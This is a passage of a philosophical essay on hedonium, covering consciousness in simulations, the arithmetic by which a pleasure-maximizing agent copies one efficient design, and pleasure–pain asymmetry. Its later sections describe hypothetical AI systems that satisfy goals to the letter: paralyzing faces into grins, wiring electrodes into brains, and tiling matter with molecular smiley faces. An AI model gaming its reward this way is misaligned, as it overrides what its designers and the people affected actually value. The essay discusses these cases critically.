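A single table for 100 such neurons would need about 10³⁰ rows, which no efficient machine would store. But if the simulated mind repeats the same blissful loop of 50 states, it uses only 50 rows. The machine can delete the others, and the simulation becomes a recording. The simulated neurons no longer affect each other, because if one of them had been in a different state, the machine would have had no row to read. Chalmers says that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system.

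Philosophers usually discuss a much larger table, which Ned Block described in 1981. It lists an output for every possible series of inputs, so it can behave exactly like a person. Chalmers shows that this table may count as implementing a person's automaton if the automaton's states have no separate parts. More generally, he proves that any system with the right outputs for every series of inputs implements such an automaton, provided it keeps a record of its inputs and has a dial. For example, suppose one device outputs zero for every number it receives, and another tests whether the number is prime before outputting zero in either case. If the first device has a record and a dial, it implements the second.

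On that definition, a device that merely behaves like a happy person could implement all of that person's computation. Chalmers finds this troubling and takes it as another reason to require separate, interacting parts.

Tononi's integrated information theory is stricter. According to Tononi and Koch (2015), every part of a conscious system must be able to affect the rest of the system and be affected by it. A fixed table affects the simulation that uses it, but nothing in the simulation changes the table, so the table can't be part of anything conscious.

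### Coarser simulation and shared parts

A coarse simulation leaves out processes inside and between neurons on the assumption that they don't matter to experience. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, thinks some of them probably do. Besides firing, neurons take part in slower electrical oscillations across the brain. These affect exactly when a neuron fires, and the timing can determine which group of neurons it is working with. A simulation that records only which neurons fire in each step would leave out both the oscillations and the exact timing.

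Godfrey-Smith adds that calculating the oscillations and storing the results in memory isn't enough, because the system has to contain some version of the physical process. If he is right, Bostrom's digital minds probably feel nothing, however detailed the simulation. Godfrey-Smith admits that he can't prove this. He also says that tiny differences in timing always make *some* difference to experience, but this is less worrying for hedonium because a pleasure that ends a millisecond early is still a pleasure.

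Under integrated information theory, the hardware can omit some physical detail. According to the theory, a conscious system exists at the scale where its parts have the most irreducible causal power over one another, and that scale may be neurons rather than molecules. If so, an engineer could build artificial neurons without copying the chemistry of biological ones.

The same theory limits how far minds can share hardware. Tononi and Koch hold that when systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. If a thousand simulated minds share one reward circuit, at most one conscious system includes that circuit. Functionalists who accept Shagrir's cases have the opposite problem, because they can find several minds in the same parts. A machine could then increase its count of happy minds by describing its existing hardware in new ways.

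### A grid of logic gates that outranks a brain

Tononi's theory measures how conscious a system is by Φ, the amount of information the system integrates. Aaronson calculated Φ for a system that hardly anyone would call conscious (*Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, May 2014).

The version of Φ that he used works as follows. Divide a system into parts A and B. Hold B's current state fixed, set A's state at random, and measure in bits how uncertain B's next state becomes. This is the effective information from A to B, or EI(A→B). Do the same in the other direction and add the results:

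Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

The system's Φ is this sum for the division where the sum is smallest relative to the size of the smaller part. For example, if two switches copy each other's position at every step, one bit passes each way, so Φ is 2. If each switch keeps its own position, Φ is 0.

Aaronson's system takes a list of n numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and outputs the polynomial's value at n points. For example, the numbers 3 and 2 give the polynomial 3 + 2t, which is 5 when t is 1 and 7 when t is 2. Changing either number changes both outputs. CDs and DVDs use this kind of calculation to correct errors. Aaronson does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime p, so that every output depends as strongly as possible on every input.

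At first, every division of the system tied for weakest, and the definition didn't say which to use. Aaronson broke the tie by using only half the points and listing each result twice. Intuitively this made the system *less* integrated, but it gave Φ a definite and very large value:

Φ = (n/2) log₂ p

This is half of all the information in the system. Aaronson thinks existing computers could manage an n of about 10¹⁴, at which point the amount would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain. Real logic gates connect to only a few others, but he says networks called expanders can spread information almost as well with only three wires per gate.

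Tononi replied with an essay, which Aaronson published and answered in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted the result and wrote that expanders are unnecessary, because even a flat square grid of XOR gates is conscious. (An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.) By Aaronson's estimate, a grid of n gates has a Φ of about √n, so a trillion gates would have a Φ of about a million. Φ grows without limit as the grid gets larger, so a large enough grid has a higher Φ than any brain. A single line of gates has a tiny Φ however long it is, and Tononi's theory doesn't count it as conscious.

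One of Tononi's defenses of the conscious grid was that a theory should be judged by facts rather than common sense, which once had the Sun going around the Earth. Aaronson replied that we need clear cases to know what a theory is about. We use "heat" to mean whatever boiling water has more of than ice, so if a new thermometer shows ice as hotter, we replace the thermometer. Similarly, he argued, a theory of consciousness should correctly classify people as conscious and toasters as not before anyone trusts it about fish or coma patients.

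A reader, Adam McKenty, objected that people can feel heat in many things but can observe consciousness directly only in themselves. Someone who had felt heat only in an electric kettle might decide that a frying pan can't be hot because it has no cord. Aaronson agreed, and said that his clear cases concern observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. This makes his test less useful for hedonium, which might feel a great deal without showing any such signs.

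Tononi also argued from the general principles behind his theory. Aaronson was more sure that his toaster isn't conscious than that those principles are true. He also couldn't see how they led to Φ in particular, especially since the definition of Φ had changed between versions.

The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex about 16 billion, but removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness. Tononi thinks this is because the cerebellum integrates information poorly. Aaronson asked how Tononi could know that the cerebellum has no separate consciousness. He argued that if common sense can settle that question, it should also be able to settle the question about the grid. This seems to be his best argument. Another reader answered that the evidence concerns only the consciousness people can report, which the theory correctly locates outside the cerebellum. That is a fair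 success for the theory, but it isn't evidence that anything is conscious when it can't report.

Finally, Tononi invited Aaronson to stare at a blank wall. Even empty space looks richly structured, with every point to the left or right of others and nearer or farther away. Tononi thinks a grid-like mechanism must create that experience. Aaronson replied that a rope looks structured too, yet under the theory, gates arranged along a rope have no consciousness.

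Aaronson and Tononi agreed that integrated information theory implies that a grid would be conscious. Aaronson considered the theory refuted, whereas Tononi considered the conscious grid a discovery. Pautz (2018), in *What is IIT?*, counts Aaronson's objection among the problems facing a theory that many people find attractive. Aaronson later explained in *Integrated Information Theory* that he doesn't mind a theory giving a grid *some* consciousness, but objects to its giving a grid vastly more than seems reasonable.

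People argue about hedonium in much the same way. A formula fits the familiar cases but has a startling implication for an unfamiliar one, and people disagree about whether their surprise is evidence against the formula. Aaronson's rule answers this only for clear cases. He considers a rock clearly not conscious, so the rule counts against any theory that implies a scratched stone is in bliss. The rule doesn't help with a detailed simulation of a euphoric brain, which is not a clear case.

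Even if Tononi is right, building an enormous grid wouldn't be enough to make hedonium. In his theory, Φ measures the amount of consciousness, while the pattern of causes and effects within the system determines what the experience is like. One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that the grid is supposed to experience empty space, with no pain or smell of roses. In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso, Haun and Tononi continue to study grid-like networks because they think a purely functional account leaves out how experience feels. An engineer would also need to know which patterns feel good.

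### What a copied happy state refers to

Even a detailed copy of a happy mind might lack something if its thoughts aren't about anything. In *Hedonium's semantic problem*, Armstrong (2015) imagines a program that has a variable called "My_happiness" set to its maximum and endlessly repeats that it has ultimate happiness. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same program would describe ultimate suffering. As with the scratched stone, nothing in the program determines which label is correct.

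Armstrong's solution is to connect the symbols to the world so thoroughly that only one interpretation makes sense. He compares the real Napoleon with a process that goes through the same mental steps but forms by chance in empty space. The real Napoleon can predict what happens around him and learn when he is wrong, while the accidental one knows nothing about its surroundings, even though they are about to destroy it. Armstrong thinks the accidental Napoleon's symbols have no meaning, but he would accept that a Napoleon's symbols had meaning in a virtual world that responded to him.

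Hedonium would have to be much larger if each part of the happy state had to be identifiable from what the program does, without relying on labels. Suppose the happy state includes enjoying a memory. Labeling something "memory", or attaching a memory module that never runs, wouldn't be enough. The program would have to store and retrieve memories in so many ways that an outsider could work out what the module was, even if a programmer renamed it "spatula".

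Copying a program many times causes further problems. An expectation can turn out right or wrong, but if a program runs identically a trillion times, each of its expectations is either right every time or wrong every time. Armstrong doubts that these still count as expectations. A mind may also value being free to explore, but it can't explore anything if copies fill all the space around it, even though its program hasn't changed.

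Commenters on LessWrong raised several objections. One said that Armstrong had confused meaning with experience. Researchers who study what makes a mental state conscious look at, for example, whether the rest of the system can use it, not whether it refers to anything outside the system. Pleasure may need a fairly complex system, but that would only limit how densely a machine could pack it, and an animal might be as happy as a person. Armstrong replied that either hedonium has to be more complex than people expect, or happiness doesn't require a sophisticated agent. He thought the minimum complexity was above the human level, because it includes both a mind and an environment rich enough to give its thoughts meaning.

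The objection is strong if pleasure is a bare feeling, because a bare feeling needn't refer to anything. But on Feldman's theory, pleasure is an attitude toward something, so a mind whose symbols don't refer to anything couldn't have it.

Another commenter pointed out that a program could include its own virtual world. Its symbols would then refer to things in that world, and it would need no contact with anything outside. The commenter meant this as a difficulty for Armstrong's account of meaning, but it also suggests that an engineer could simplify the process by giving each mind a small virtual world. That world would still have to respond to what the mind did, so a recording wouldn't be enough.

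A third commenter proposed filling the universe with human brains whose pleasure centers are constantly stimulated. They would presumably feel real pleasure while having few worthwhile experiences, so it seems unlikely that a digital version would need a rich life to feel pleasure. Armstrong asked in what sense these people would still be human if they never had other experiences or used their memories. He suggested that if a surgeon could lobotomize them without changing anything, they are in effect already lobotomized. This is a good reason to doubt that they live human lives, but it doesn't show that they feel no pleasure.

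Armstrong says he probably wouldn't object to a universe full of varied agents who explored, made choices and were extremely happy, but he isn't sure "hedonium" is the best word for them.

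## Why maximizing pleasure leads to uniform copies

Armstrong would probably accept a universe full of varied, happy agents, but an agent that maximizes total pleasure would be unlikely to build such a universe. It would look for the most efficient design and copy it until the resources ran out. This follows from arithmetic and a few assumptions, some of which are easy to doubt.

### The whole budget goes to the best ratio

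Suppose an agent has a fixed budget C and several types of pleasant process to choose from. One unit of type i has value vᵢ and costs cᵢ, and the agent builds nᵢ units of it. The agent wants to make

Σ nᵢvᵢ

as large as possible while keeping the total cost, Σ nᵢcᵢ, within C.

A joule used on type i produces 1/cᵢ units, which are worth vᵢ/cᵢ in total. If another type has a higher ratio, moving the joule there raises the total value. This is true however many joules the agent has already moved, so the agent keeps moving them until all the energy goes to the type with the highest v/c.

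For example, suppose the agent has 600 joules and can simulate concerts, massages or warm baths.

| Experience | Value | Cost in joules | Value per joule | Total from 600 joules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 50 | 100 | 0.50 | 300 |
| Massage | 12 | 20 | 0.60 | 360 |
| Warm bath | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 400 |

Each bath is much less pleasant than a concert, but the agent builds 200 baths and nothing else. Dividing the budget equally among all three types would give a total pleasure of only about 353. A type whose ratio is even 0.1% below the best one gets nothing, so the agent is free to mix types only when they tie exactly for the best ratio.

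An essay on the EA Forum, *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future*, states the rule as simulating whatever pleasure has the best ratio of pleasingness to computational complexity. In one example, a machine simulates a man who is about to propose to his girlfriend and then hears her say yes, and it runs this moment on a loop. If the relationship had lasted three years and the moment lasts ten seconds, the machine could run the moment more than nine million times with the computation needed to simulate the whole relationship once.

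Leaving out most of the brain would save more. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If a circuit of one million neurons could feel the same amount of pleasure, and each neuron used the same energy, the agent could run 86,000 circuits in place of one brain. Nobody knows whether a million neurons can feel anything, so the number is only an illustration. But the circuits would produce more total pleasure than the brain as long as each felt more than 1/86,000 as much.

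The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a human brain uses about 20. Ignoring losses and the energy needed for construction, 1% of the Sun's output could run about 2 × 10²³ brains, or 1.6 × 10²⁸ of the smaller circuits.

Doubt about whether the circuits feel anything wouldn't necessarily stop the agent. Suppose it gives them a 1% chance of feeling as much as a brain does and a 99% chance of feeling nothing. Their expected pleasure per joule is still 860 times that of a brain.

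The agent also wouldn't hedge between theories of pleasure. Suppose it gives one theory a 60% chance of being right and a rival theory 40%. It has a design for each theory, and each design produces no pleasure if the other theory is right. The two designs are equally efficient if they work. The agent would put everything into the first design and accept a 40% chance of filling the universe with things of no value. Splitting the budget would guarantee some pleasure but lower the expected total.

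### Adding, copying and constant costs

The derivation assumes that the values of separate minds are added together. An agent that cared about average pleasure would choose the design with the highest v and ignore the resources it needs. It might still make every mind the same, but it would have no reason to make many.

The derivation also assumes that an identical copy of an experience adds as much value as the original. If exact repeats added nothing, the agent would produce the most efficient experience once, then the next most efficient, and so on. The experiences would probably still be very similar. A circuit of one million neurons, each either on or off, has 2^1,000,000 possible states. Unless pleasant states are extraordinarily rare, the agent could fill the universe with nearly identical pleasures without repeating one.

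The third assumption is that each new unit takes as many resources to build as the last one. If the best design needs a rare element, units take more resources to build as the element runs out, and at some point the agent switches to another design.

The resources needed to build something can also depend on what else the agent builds. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* compares simulated societies to the online game World of Warcraft. When a hundred players are in separate places, each needs only one connection to the server. When they gather in one place, the game also has to update every player about every other player. This creates 4,950 pairs of players to keep track of, which slows the game down.

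Simulated people who met would likewise need to keep track of each other. Suppose a solitary person takes 100 joules to run and each acquaintance adds 1 joule. In a community of 1,001 people who all know each other, each person takes 1,100 joules, so the agent could run eleven solitary people for every sociable one. Company would have to make people more than eleven times as happy to justify the extra energy. According to the essay, there is little reason to expect this, because whoever designs the minds can probably make the solitary ones as happy as they like.

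### Many faint pleasures or a few strong ones

So far each type has had a fixed intensity. Now let the agent choose it, and suppose that a unit of intensity v costs

a + bv².

Here a is the overhead, meaning whatever it takes to have a subject of experience at all. The second part is the cost of intensity, and doubling the intensity makes it four times as large. The agent wants the highest value per cost, which is v/(a + bv²). At low intensities this ratio rises with v, because the overhead is spread over more pleasure. At high intensities it falls, because the squared term takes over. It peaks where the two parts of the cost are equal, at

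v = √(a/b).

With b = 1 and a budget of 20,000, cutting the overhead from 100 to 1 has this effect:

| Overhead a | Best intensity | Cost per unit | Number of units | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The total rises tenfold while each pleasure becomes a tenth as strong. If the agent had kept the old intensity of 10 after the cut, each one would have used 101 units of resources and the total would have reached only about 1,980, so most of the gain comes from making the pleasures fainter.

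An agent that strips minds down very thoroughly might produce a huge number of barely pleasant moments rather than the euphoric minds Bostrom describes. In a reply to Shulman, Knutsson (2017) argues more generally that the most energy-efficient pleasure need not be the most intense. He considers it an open question whether optimized hardware would be more efficient if it combined units of pleasure into one strong experience or spread them across many weak ones.

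The squared term is only an illustration, and nobody knows how the resources needed to produce pleasure rise with its intensity. If they rose as a + bv, more intensity would always yield more pleasure for the resources used, so the agent would make every unit as intense as it could, and the units would still be copies of one design.

*The potatium shockwave* (Trammell 2019) applies a similar idea to robots that copy themselves from planet to planet and make hedonium. (The title presumably alludes to "muzak and potatoes", Derek Parfit's phrase for lives barely worth living.) Trammell assumes that each further improvement to an experience takes more resources than the one before. He concludes that robots maximizing total welfare would create a mix of mediocre experiences rather than fully optimize each planet. If time is finite, they would generally get closer to full optimization, because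 expanding through space brings diminishing returns.

A small example, not Trammell's, shows how both effects can arise. Suppose a planet has 100 units of resources, and spending x of them on welfare produces 10√x units of pleasure. Robots that spend everything on the first planet get 100 units of pleasure. If they spend half, they get about 71 and have 50 units of resources left. Suppose that is enough to settle a second planet of the same size. Spending everything there brings the total to about 171. On the last planet they can reach, holding back half gains them nothing, so they optimize it fully.

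How much welfare the robots have to give up depends on how much of their resources expansion takes. In another post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), Shulman argues that it takes very little. He imagines two civilizations that start colonizing at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to create happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can spread almost as fast as the Locusts and start producing welfare after reaching the most distant galaxies they can.

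The Eudaimonians' probes need some instructions that the Locusts' probes don't, but any probe already needs so much information and machinery that Shulman thinks the extra instructions might slow it by a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind while the Locusts traveled ten billion light-years.

Even that would eventually be too much in an infinite race. But the universe is expanding, so only galaxies within some billions of light-years are reachable. Pearce accepts the same limit on a utilitronium shockwave, though he warns that cosmology is in flux. The limit also explains why an agent would have a fixed budget.

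The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in a comment that the plan requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. If he is right, mediocre planets might be temporary. The robots could concentrate on spreading first, and fully optimize each planet once it was too far behind the frontier to help with expansion.

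### Why values that reward variety do not tile

The results change much more if extra units of the same type become less valuable. Suppose all units of a type together have a value of √(nv) instead of nv. An agent that spends s joules on a type then gets √(s × v/c) from it, and one more joule adds about

½ √((v/c)/s).

The first joules spent on a neglected type add a lot, and later ones add less. The agent therefore divides its energy among the types until an extra joule would add the same amount for any of them. This happens when the energy spent on each type is proportional to its v/c.

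With a budget of 300 joules and two types with ratios of 2 and 1, the agent spends 200 joules on the first and 100 on the second, for a total of √400 + √100 = 30. Spending everything on the first would give √600, or about 24.5. The type that is twice as efficient gets two thirds of the budget, whereas simple addition would have given it everything.

Under this rule, designs that need a lot of energy get only a small share of it. If the energy is split between ordinary brains and million-neuron circuits at a ratio of 1 to 86,000, brains get about one part in 86,001. With 1% of the Sun's output to divide, that share would still run about 2 × 10¹⁸ brains, more than 200 million times the number of people alive today.

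The square root shows one way Vladimir_Nesov and colleagues can be right that uniform matter is never optimal for more complex values, but caring about several things isn't enough to prevent uniformity. An agent that values pleasure and friendship and simply adds them up will look for the arrangement with the most pleasure-plus-friendship per joule and copy that. The copies might be pairs of friends having the same conversation, or whole villages. They would be more complex than a blissful circuit, but the universe would be just as repetitive. To avoid this, the agent needs values that don't simply add, for example by valuing a second identical village less than the first.

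To produce real variety, the agent also needs a sensible rule for which differences make a new type. Under the square-root rule, 10,000 equally efficient types produce 100 times as much value as one type with the same budget. If a slightly different shade of blue in the background counted as a new type, the agent could get the same gain by using 10,000 shades. Whether variety has moral value at all is a separate question.

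### Whether pain is as cheap as pleasure

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that wants pain. Shulman writes H for the pleasure per joule of hedonium and D for the pain per joule of dolorium. If civilizations spend E₁ joules on hedonium and E₂ on dolorium, the net pleasure is roughly

H × E₁ − D × E₂.

Shulman expects H and D to be equal because pleasure and pain should need similar machinery. If pleasure must be open to conscious reflection and connected to memory and decisions, so must pain. If H and D are equal, a hedonistic utilitarian would judge the future good on balance even if it contained only somewhat more hedonium than dolorium. Shulman thinks even quite weak benevolence could be enough to produce that surplus.

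Whether H equals D matters a lot. Suppose civilizations put 2% of their energy into hedonium and 1% into dolorium. If H = D, the result is as good as putting 1% into hedonium and none into dolorium. If D is three times H, the result is bad by the same amount.

The obvious reason to doubt that pleasure can be as intense as pain is that the worst pains people know seem much stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman attributes this difference to evolution. An animal loses far more chances to reproduce by dying than it gains by mating once, so we should expect deadly injury to feel worse than an orgasm feels good. This reason wouldn't apply to hedonium, which doesn't have to keep an animal alive.

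An essay on Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik's website, helps explain why an animal might need pain. Tomasik quotes the computer scientist Len Schubert on a robot that learns only from positive feelings. If the robot enjoys taking care of an injured leg, it will try to get injured. If it enjoys having just avoided an injury, it will look for danger. Hedonium has no limbs to protect, so its designer can ignore this problem.

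Tomasik also suggests why brains have separate systems for pleasure and pain. He draws on Yew-Kwang Ng's claim that emotions use a lot of energy. If one group of neurons represented everything from agony to bliss by how fast it fired, it would have to keep firing at a medium rate during ordinary moments. Two separate systems can stay mostly quiet until something unusual happens.

Shulman's equality would fail in the one-system brain, where the worst agony would take no firing and the greatest bliss would take the most, so pain would need far less energy than pleasure. A hedonium engineer could try reversing the code so that silence meant bliss, but it's doubtful that relabeling the neurons would change what the brain felt. The equality seems safer for hardware with two matching systems, though assuming that they match partly assumes what Shulman wants to show.

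In a comment on Shulman's post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that horrific pain is easy to cause by stimulating nerves while pleasure seems hard to induce. Gwern suggested that pleasure may require more order than pain, and therefore more resources to create and maintain. Shulman replied that well-functioning bodies are indeed more orderly than damaged ones, but that evolution attached pain to damage, and an artificial mind needn't be built the same way. Pain's direct route through the nerves also makes evolutionary sense, because damage is easy to detect at one spot, whereas many good things are harder to identify.

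Shulman's argument seems stronger. There are many more ways to print gibberish than a poem, but a page of either uses about the same amount of ink. Gwern answered that a mind that cares about the outside world, and has true information about it, can be satisfied only if someone arranges the world to suit it. Some happy minds would therefore require a lot of resources. This is less of a problem for hedonium, because its designer can choose a mind that cares only about its own state, or one that delights in something already true.

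The number of bad states may matter more during development. A poem takes longer to write than gibberish, even if both cost the same to print. Knutsson notes that Shulman's equality leaves out the cost of producing the optimized hardware and software, and dolorium might be easier to create even if it uses as much energy to run. The cost of the initial research would hardly matter to a civilization that then makes 10²⁸ copies, but it could matter a great deal to a group with few resources.

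In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding largely accepts that dying mattered more to our ancestors' reproduction than any single success did, but he asks why anyone should start by assuming that pleasure and suffering are symmetrical. On some Epicurean views, the greatest pleasure is the complete absence of pain, so no state is as far above contentment as torture is below it. People also haven't come close to feeling the worst possible suffering, so their experience gives them no reason to assume that unfamiliar pleasures will balance unfamiliar pains.

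Vinding adds that intense suffering may remain useful wherever future minds compete. This is a reason to expect more suffering, but it doesn't show whether dolorium would take fewer resources to make than hedonium. A commenter on Shulman's post worried that groups that want to make hedonium would have rivals, who could threaten to make dolorium to extort resources from them. Shulman asked whether such threats would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure.

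### What counts as one unit

Knutsson makes the more basic objection that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He imagines someone asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, and calls their units the "fearon" and the "pridon". Comparing fearons per joule with pridons per joule requires knowing how much fear makes one fearon.

Shulman suggests comparing pleasure and pain using evidence such as the choices agents make and the number of neuron-equivalents involved. Knutsson replies that counting neurons helps only if we already know that the quantities of pleasure and pain are equal. Choices look more promising, since a person who accepts an hour of toothache for a day at the beach has made some kind of trade between the two. But hedonium and dolorium would normally be different minds, so no one would feel both and be able to judge whether the trade was worth it.

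One proposal is to measure pleasure in units of the smallest difference a subject can notice. Suppose Anna and Ben both go from feeling neutral to enjoying their soup equally, but Anna can distinguish ten levels of enjoyment along the way and Ben can distinguish a thousand. By this measure, Ben has gained a hundred times as much pleasure. An engineer could then make hedonium that scores better on this measure by making minds more discriminating, without making them happier. Knutsson says that a machine designed to maximize noticeable differences might strike some people as having cheated.

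His complaint also affects the choice among designs for pleasure alone. Multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves the best design unchanged, but moving the zero point can change it. Suppose design A has a value of 10 and uses 10 units of resources, while design B has a value of 1 and uses 2. A yields 1 per unit and B yields 0.5, so the agent builds A. If the zero point should have been five units lower, the values are 15 and 6, the yields become 1.5 and 3, and the agent should have built B. It may not be possible to find the right zero point from behavior, since adding a constant to every reward can leave a learning agent's best actions unchanged.

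Time raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a simulated minute of bliss takes one joule to compute, whether the computer finishes it in one minute or in ten. The slower run contains ten times as much pleasure for the same energy if we measure pleasure by clock time, but no more if we measure it by the steps the mind goes through.

In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen considers two accounts of what it means for time to feel longer. He argues that it is implausible on either account that felt duration in itself changes how much an experience contributes to someone's welfare. If he is right, an engineer can't improve hedonium just by making each pleasant moment seem longer. But if clock time counts instead, the engineer should run the minds as slowly as the hardware can manage without using more energy.

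## The case that hedonium is a mistake about what was valued

The calculation that favors uniform copies starts from an assumed value for each experience. If an engineer assigns the wrong value to a process, the error applies to every copy. Critics of hedonium expect such an error, either because the machine's test for pleasure is wrong or because pleasure is only part of what people cared about. Evidence for one of these mistakes isn't always evidence for the other.

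### Goals satisfied to the letter

In Bostrom's examples of perverse instantiation, each new goal is meant to fix a problem with the previous one. A machine whose goal is to make people smile could paralyze their faces in a permanent grin. If its programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they instead ask it to make people happy, it could put electrodes in the pleasure centers of people's brains. It could satisfy that goal even better by copying everyone's mind into a computer, giving the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, and repeating a short stretch of the resulting bliss forever.

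A hedonist can reject the grin as easily as anyone, because a paralyzed face isn't pleasure, but would find it much harder to say what is wrong with the loop.

None of these machines is malicious. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that this kind of machine does what achieves its goal, whereas genies in stories often trick people on purpose to teach them a lesson about rash wishes. The post itself compares two mistakes with a GPS. If someone connects its wires wrongly, it probably won't work at all, but if someone types in the wrong address, it works very well and takes them to the wrong place. Perverse instantiation is like the wrong address, so making the machine more capable doesn't help.

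In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an all-powerful genie that enforces whatever moral theory people give it, exactly as stated. If people give it hedonistic utilitarianism, it fills the universe with hedonium.

What a machine built to maximize pleasure would do depends on how it defines pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm consider a definition based on hedonic hotspots, which on one account add a "gloss" of pleasure to sensations that aren't pleasant in themselves. A machine with this definition could add as much gloss as possible to everything people feel. It could also rewire their brains so that lying still on the ground felt wonderful, which would be easier. If the definition covers anything that works as a reward signal, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds, each raising its signal to the highest number it can.

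### Tiny molecular smiley faces

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines whose basic motive was love for people. Engineers would first train a fairly simple system to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more capable machines as a source of reward, so that the machines would learn to do whatever made people happy.

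Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and the founder of LessWrong, replied that a superintelligent machine of this kind would fill its part of the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the recognizer gives a high score to anything shaped like a smile, the machine gets the most reward per atom from the smallest shape that qualifies.

Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was assuming a very poor version of the plan. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recognizer that reads faces and voices better than people do. People can easily tell a molecular picture of a smile from a happy person, so a better recognizer could too.

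Yudkowsky thought this missed the problem, because engineers can check a recognizer only on the examples they have. He liked to illustrate this with a story about tanks, which Muehlhauser and Helm quote from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. The army trained a neural network to tell photographs of a forest with tanks from photographs without them. The network also did well on pictures it had not seen, but it failed on a new set. Someone then noticed that all the original tank pictures came from a sunny day and all the others from a cloudy one. The network had learned to detect shadows. The story may be a legend, but networks can make this kind of mistake.

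Hibbard seems right about literal smiley faces, since engineers can add pictures of them to the training examples and label them "not happy". But the machine will then look for whatever gets the highest score from the improved recognizer. Even if the recognizer is better than people at judging human faces, we would still know little about how it would judge the countless arrangements of matter that nobody has ever seen.

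Suppose Hibbard gets the recognizer he asks for, one that detects happiness itself without error. The machine would then gain nothing by making smiley faces. It may put electrodes in many human brains if it is rewarded only for human happiness, and it will probably build hedonium if it is rewarded for happiness in any mind. A perfect recognizer rules out false pleasure, but that doesn't show that the machine should maximize real pleasure.

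### Pleasure as a proxy for good lives

The argument that even real pleasure can be the wrong target goes roughly like this:

1. In the cases from which people learned to value pleasure, it was part of a life with other things in it, and more pleasure usually went with a better life.
2. A powerful search for pleasure per joule will find processes that have pleasure but lack the rest of a life.
3. If two things have always gone together, approving of the cases where they occur doesn't show which of the two people approved of.

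So the greatest possible amount of pleasure might have little value.

This resembles the problem of the device that had one brain process associated with pleasure but not the other, where the translation was no longer guaranteed to hold. In that case it was uncertain whether the device felt pleasure, whereas here everyone can agree that it does and still disagree about whether that is what they valued.

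The first premise exaggerates a little, because even now pleasure doesn't always go with a good life. Heroin can feel wonderful while it ruins someone's life, though a hedonist can easily explain this, since the addict loses more pleasure later. A clearer test is a man who secretly enjoys watching recordings of fatal accidents, never harms anyone, and never feels worse for it. Many people think his enjoyment adds nothing good to the world. That counts somewhat against hedonism, but it is a judgment about cruelty, which hedonium doesn't involve.

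If the third premise is right and past cases can't show that people valued pleasure, they also can't show that people valued whole lives and not the pleasure in them. Someone who has eaten only ripe red apples might like them because they are ripe or because they are red, and can find out by tasting a ripe green one. There is no equivalent test for hedonium, because hedonium can't report whether anything is missing, and a person who turned into it would no longer be there to compare it with their earlier life.

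The proxy argument therefore raises doubts about hedonium, but to show that hedonium is a mistake, its critics need to identify something else that people value.

### What a harder search does to a proxy

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target." Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, distinguished several ways this can happen.

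*Regressional* Goodhart comes from choosing the winner of a noisy contest. Suppose a design's score is its real value plus an independent error. Both follow bell curves that are centered on zero and have the same spread. Then, on average, half of any score is error:

E[value | score = s] = s/2.

If an engineer tests 1,000 designs, the best score will be about 4.6 times the spread in real value, but the winning design will really be worth about 2.3 times that spread. An engineer who could see the real values would have found a design worth about 3.2 times the spread. This is disappointing, but designs with higher scores are still better on average.

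The outcome is much worse if a few of the errors are enormous. Suppose one design in 10,000 is a fake that feels nothing but scores 100 on the test. An engineer who tries ten designs has about a 0.1% chance of finding a fake. An engineer who tries 100,000 will almost certainly find at least one, and will choose it because no genuine design scores anywhere near 100. The same test therefore works quite well in a small search but almost always fails in a large one.

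*Extremal* Goodhart doesn't need any noise. It happens when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases changes in extreme ones. Let x be the amount of pleasure in a life, and suppose that the life's goodness is

g = 2x − 0.1x²,

because very strong pleasure crowds out other things that make the life good. Ordinary lives have an x between 0 and 5.

| Pleasure x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
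|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness g | 0 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 10 | 0 | −30 |

For the six ordinary lives, the correlation between pleasure and goodness is above 0.99. The best-fitting straight line through them predicts a goodness of about 30 when x is 20, but the formula gives 0.

A hedonist will reject the formula. If pleasure is the only good, the line should be straight throughout, and the six ordinary lives fit a straight line almost perfectly. The example therefore doesn't refute hedonism, but it does show that ordinary lives give us very little help in choosing between hedonism and a view that agrees with it in almost every case people have examined.

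### Solutions at the edge

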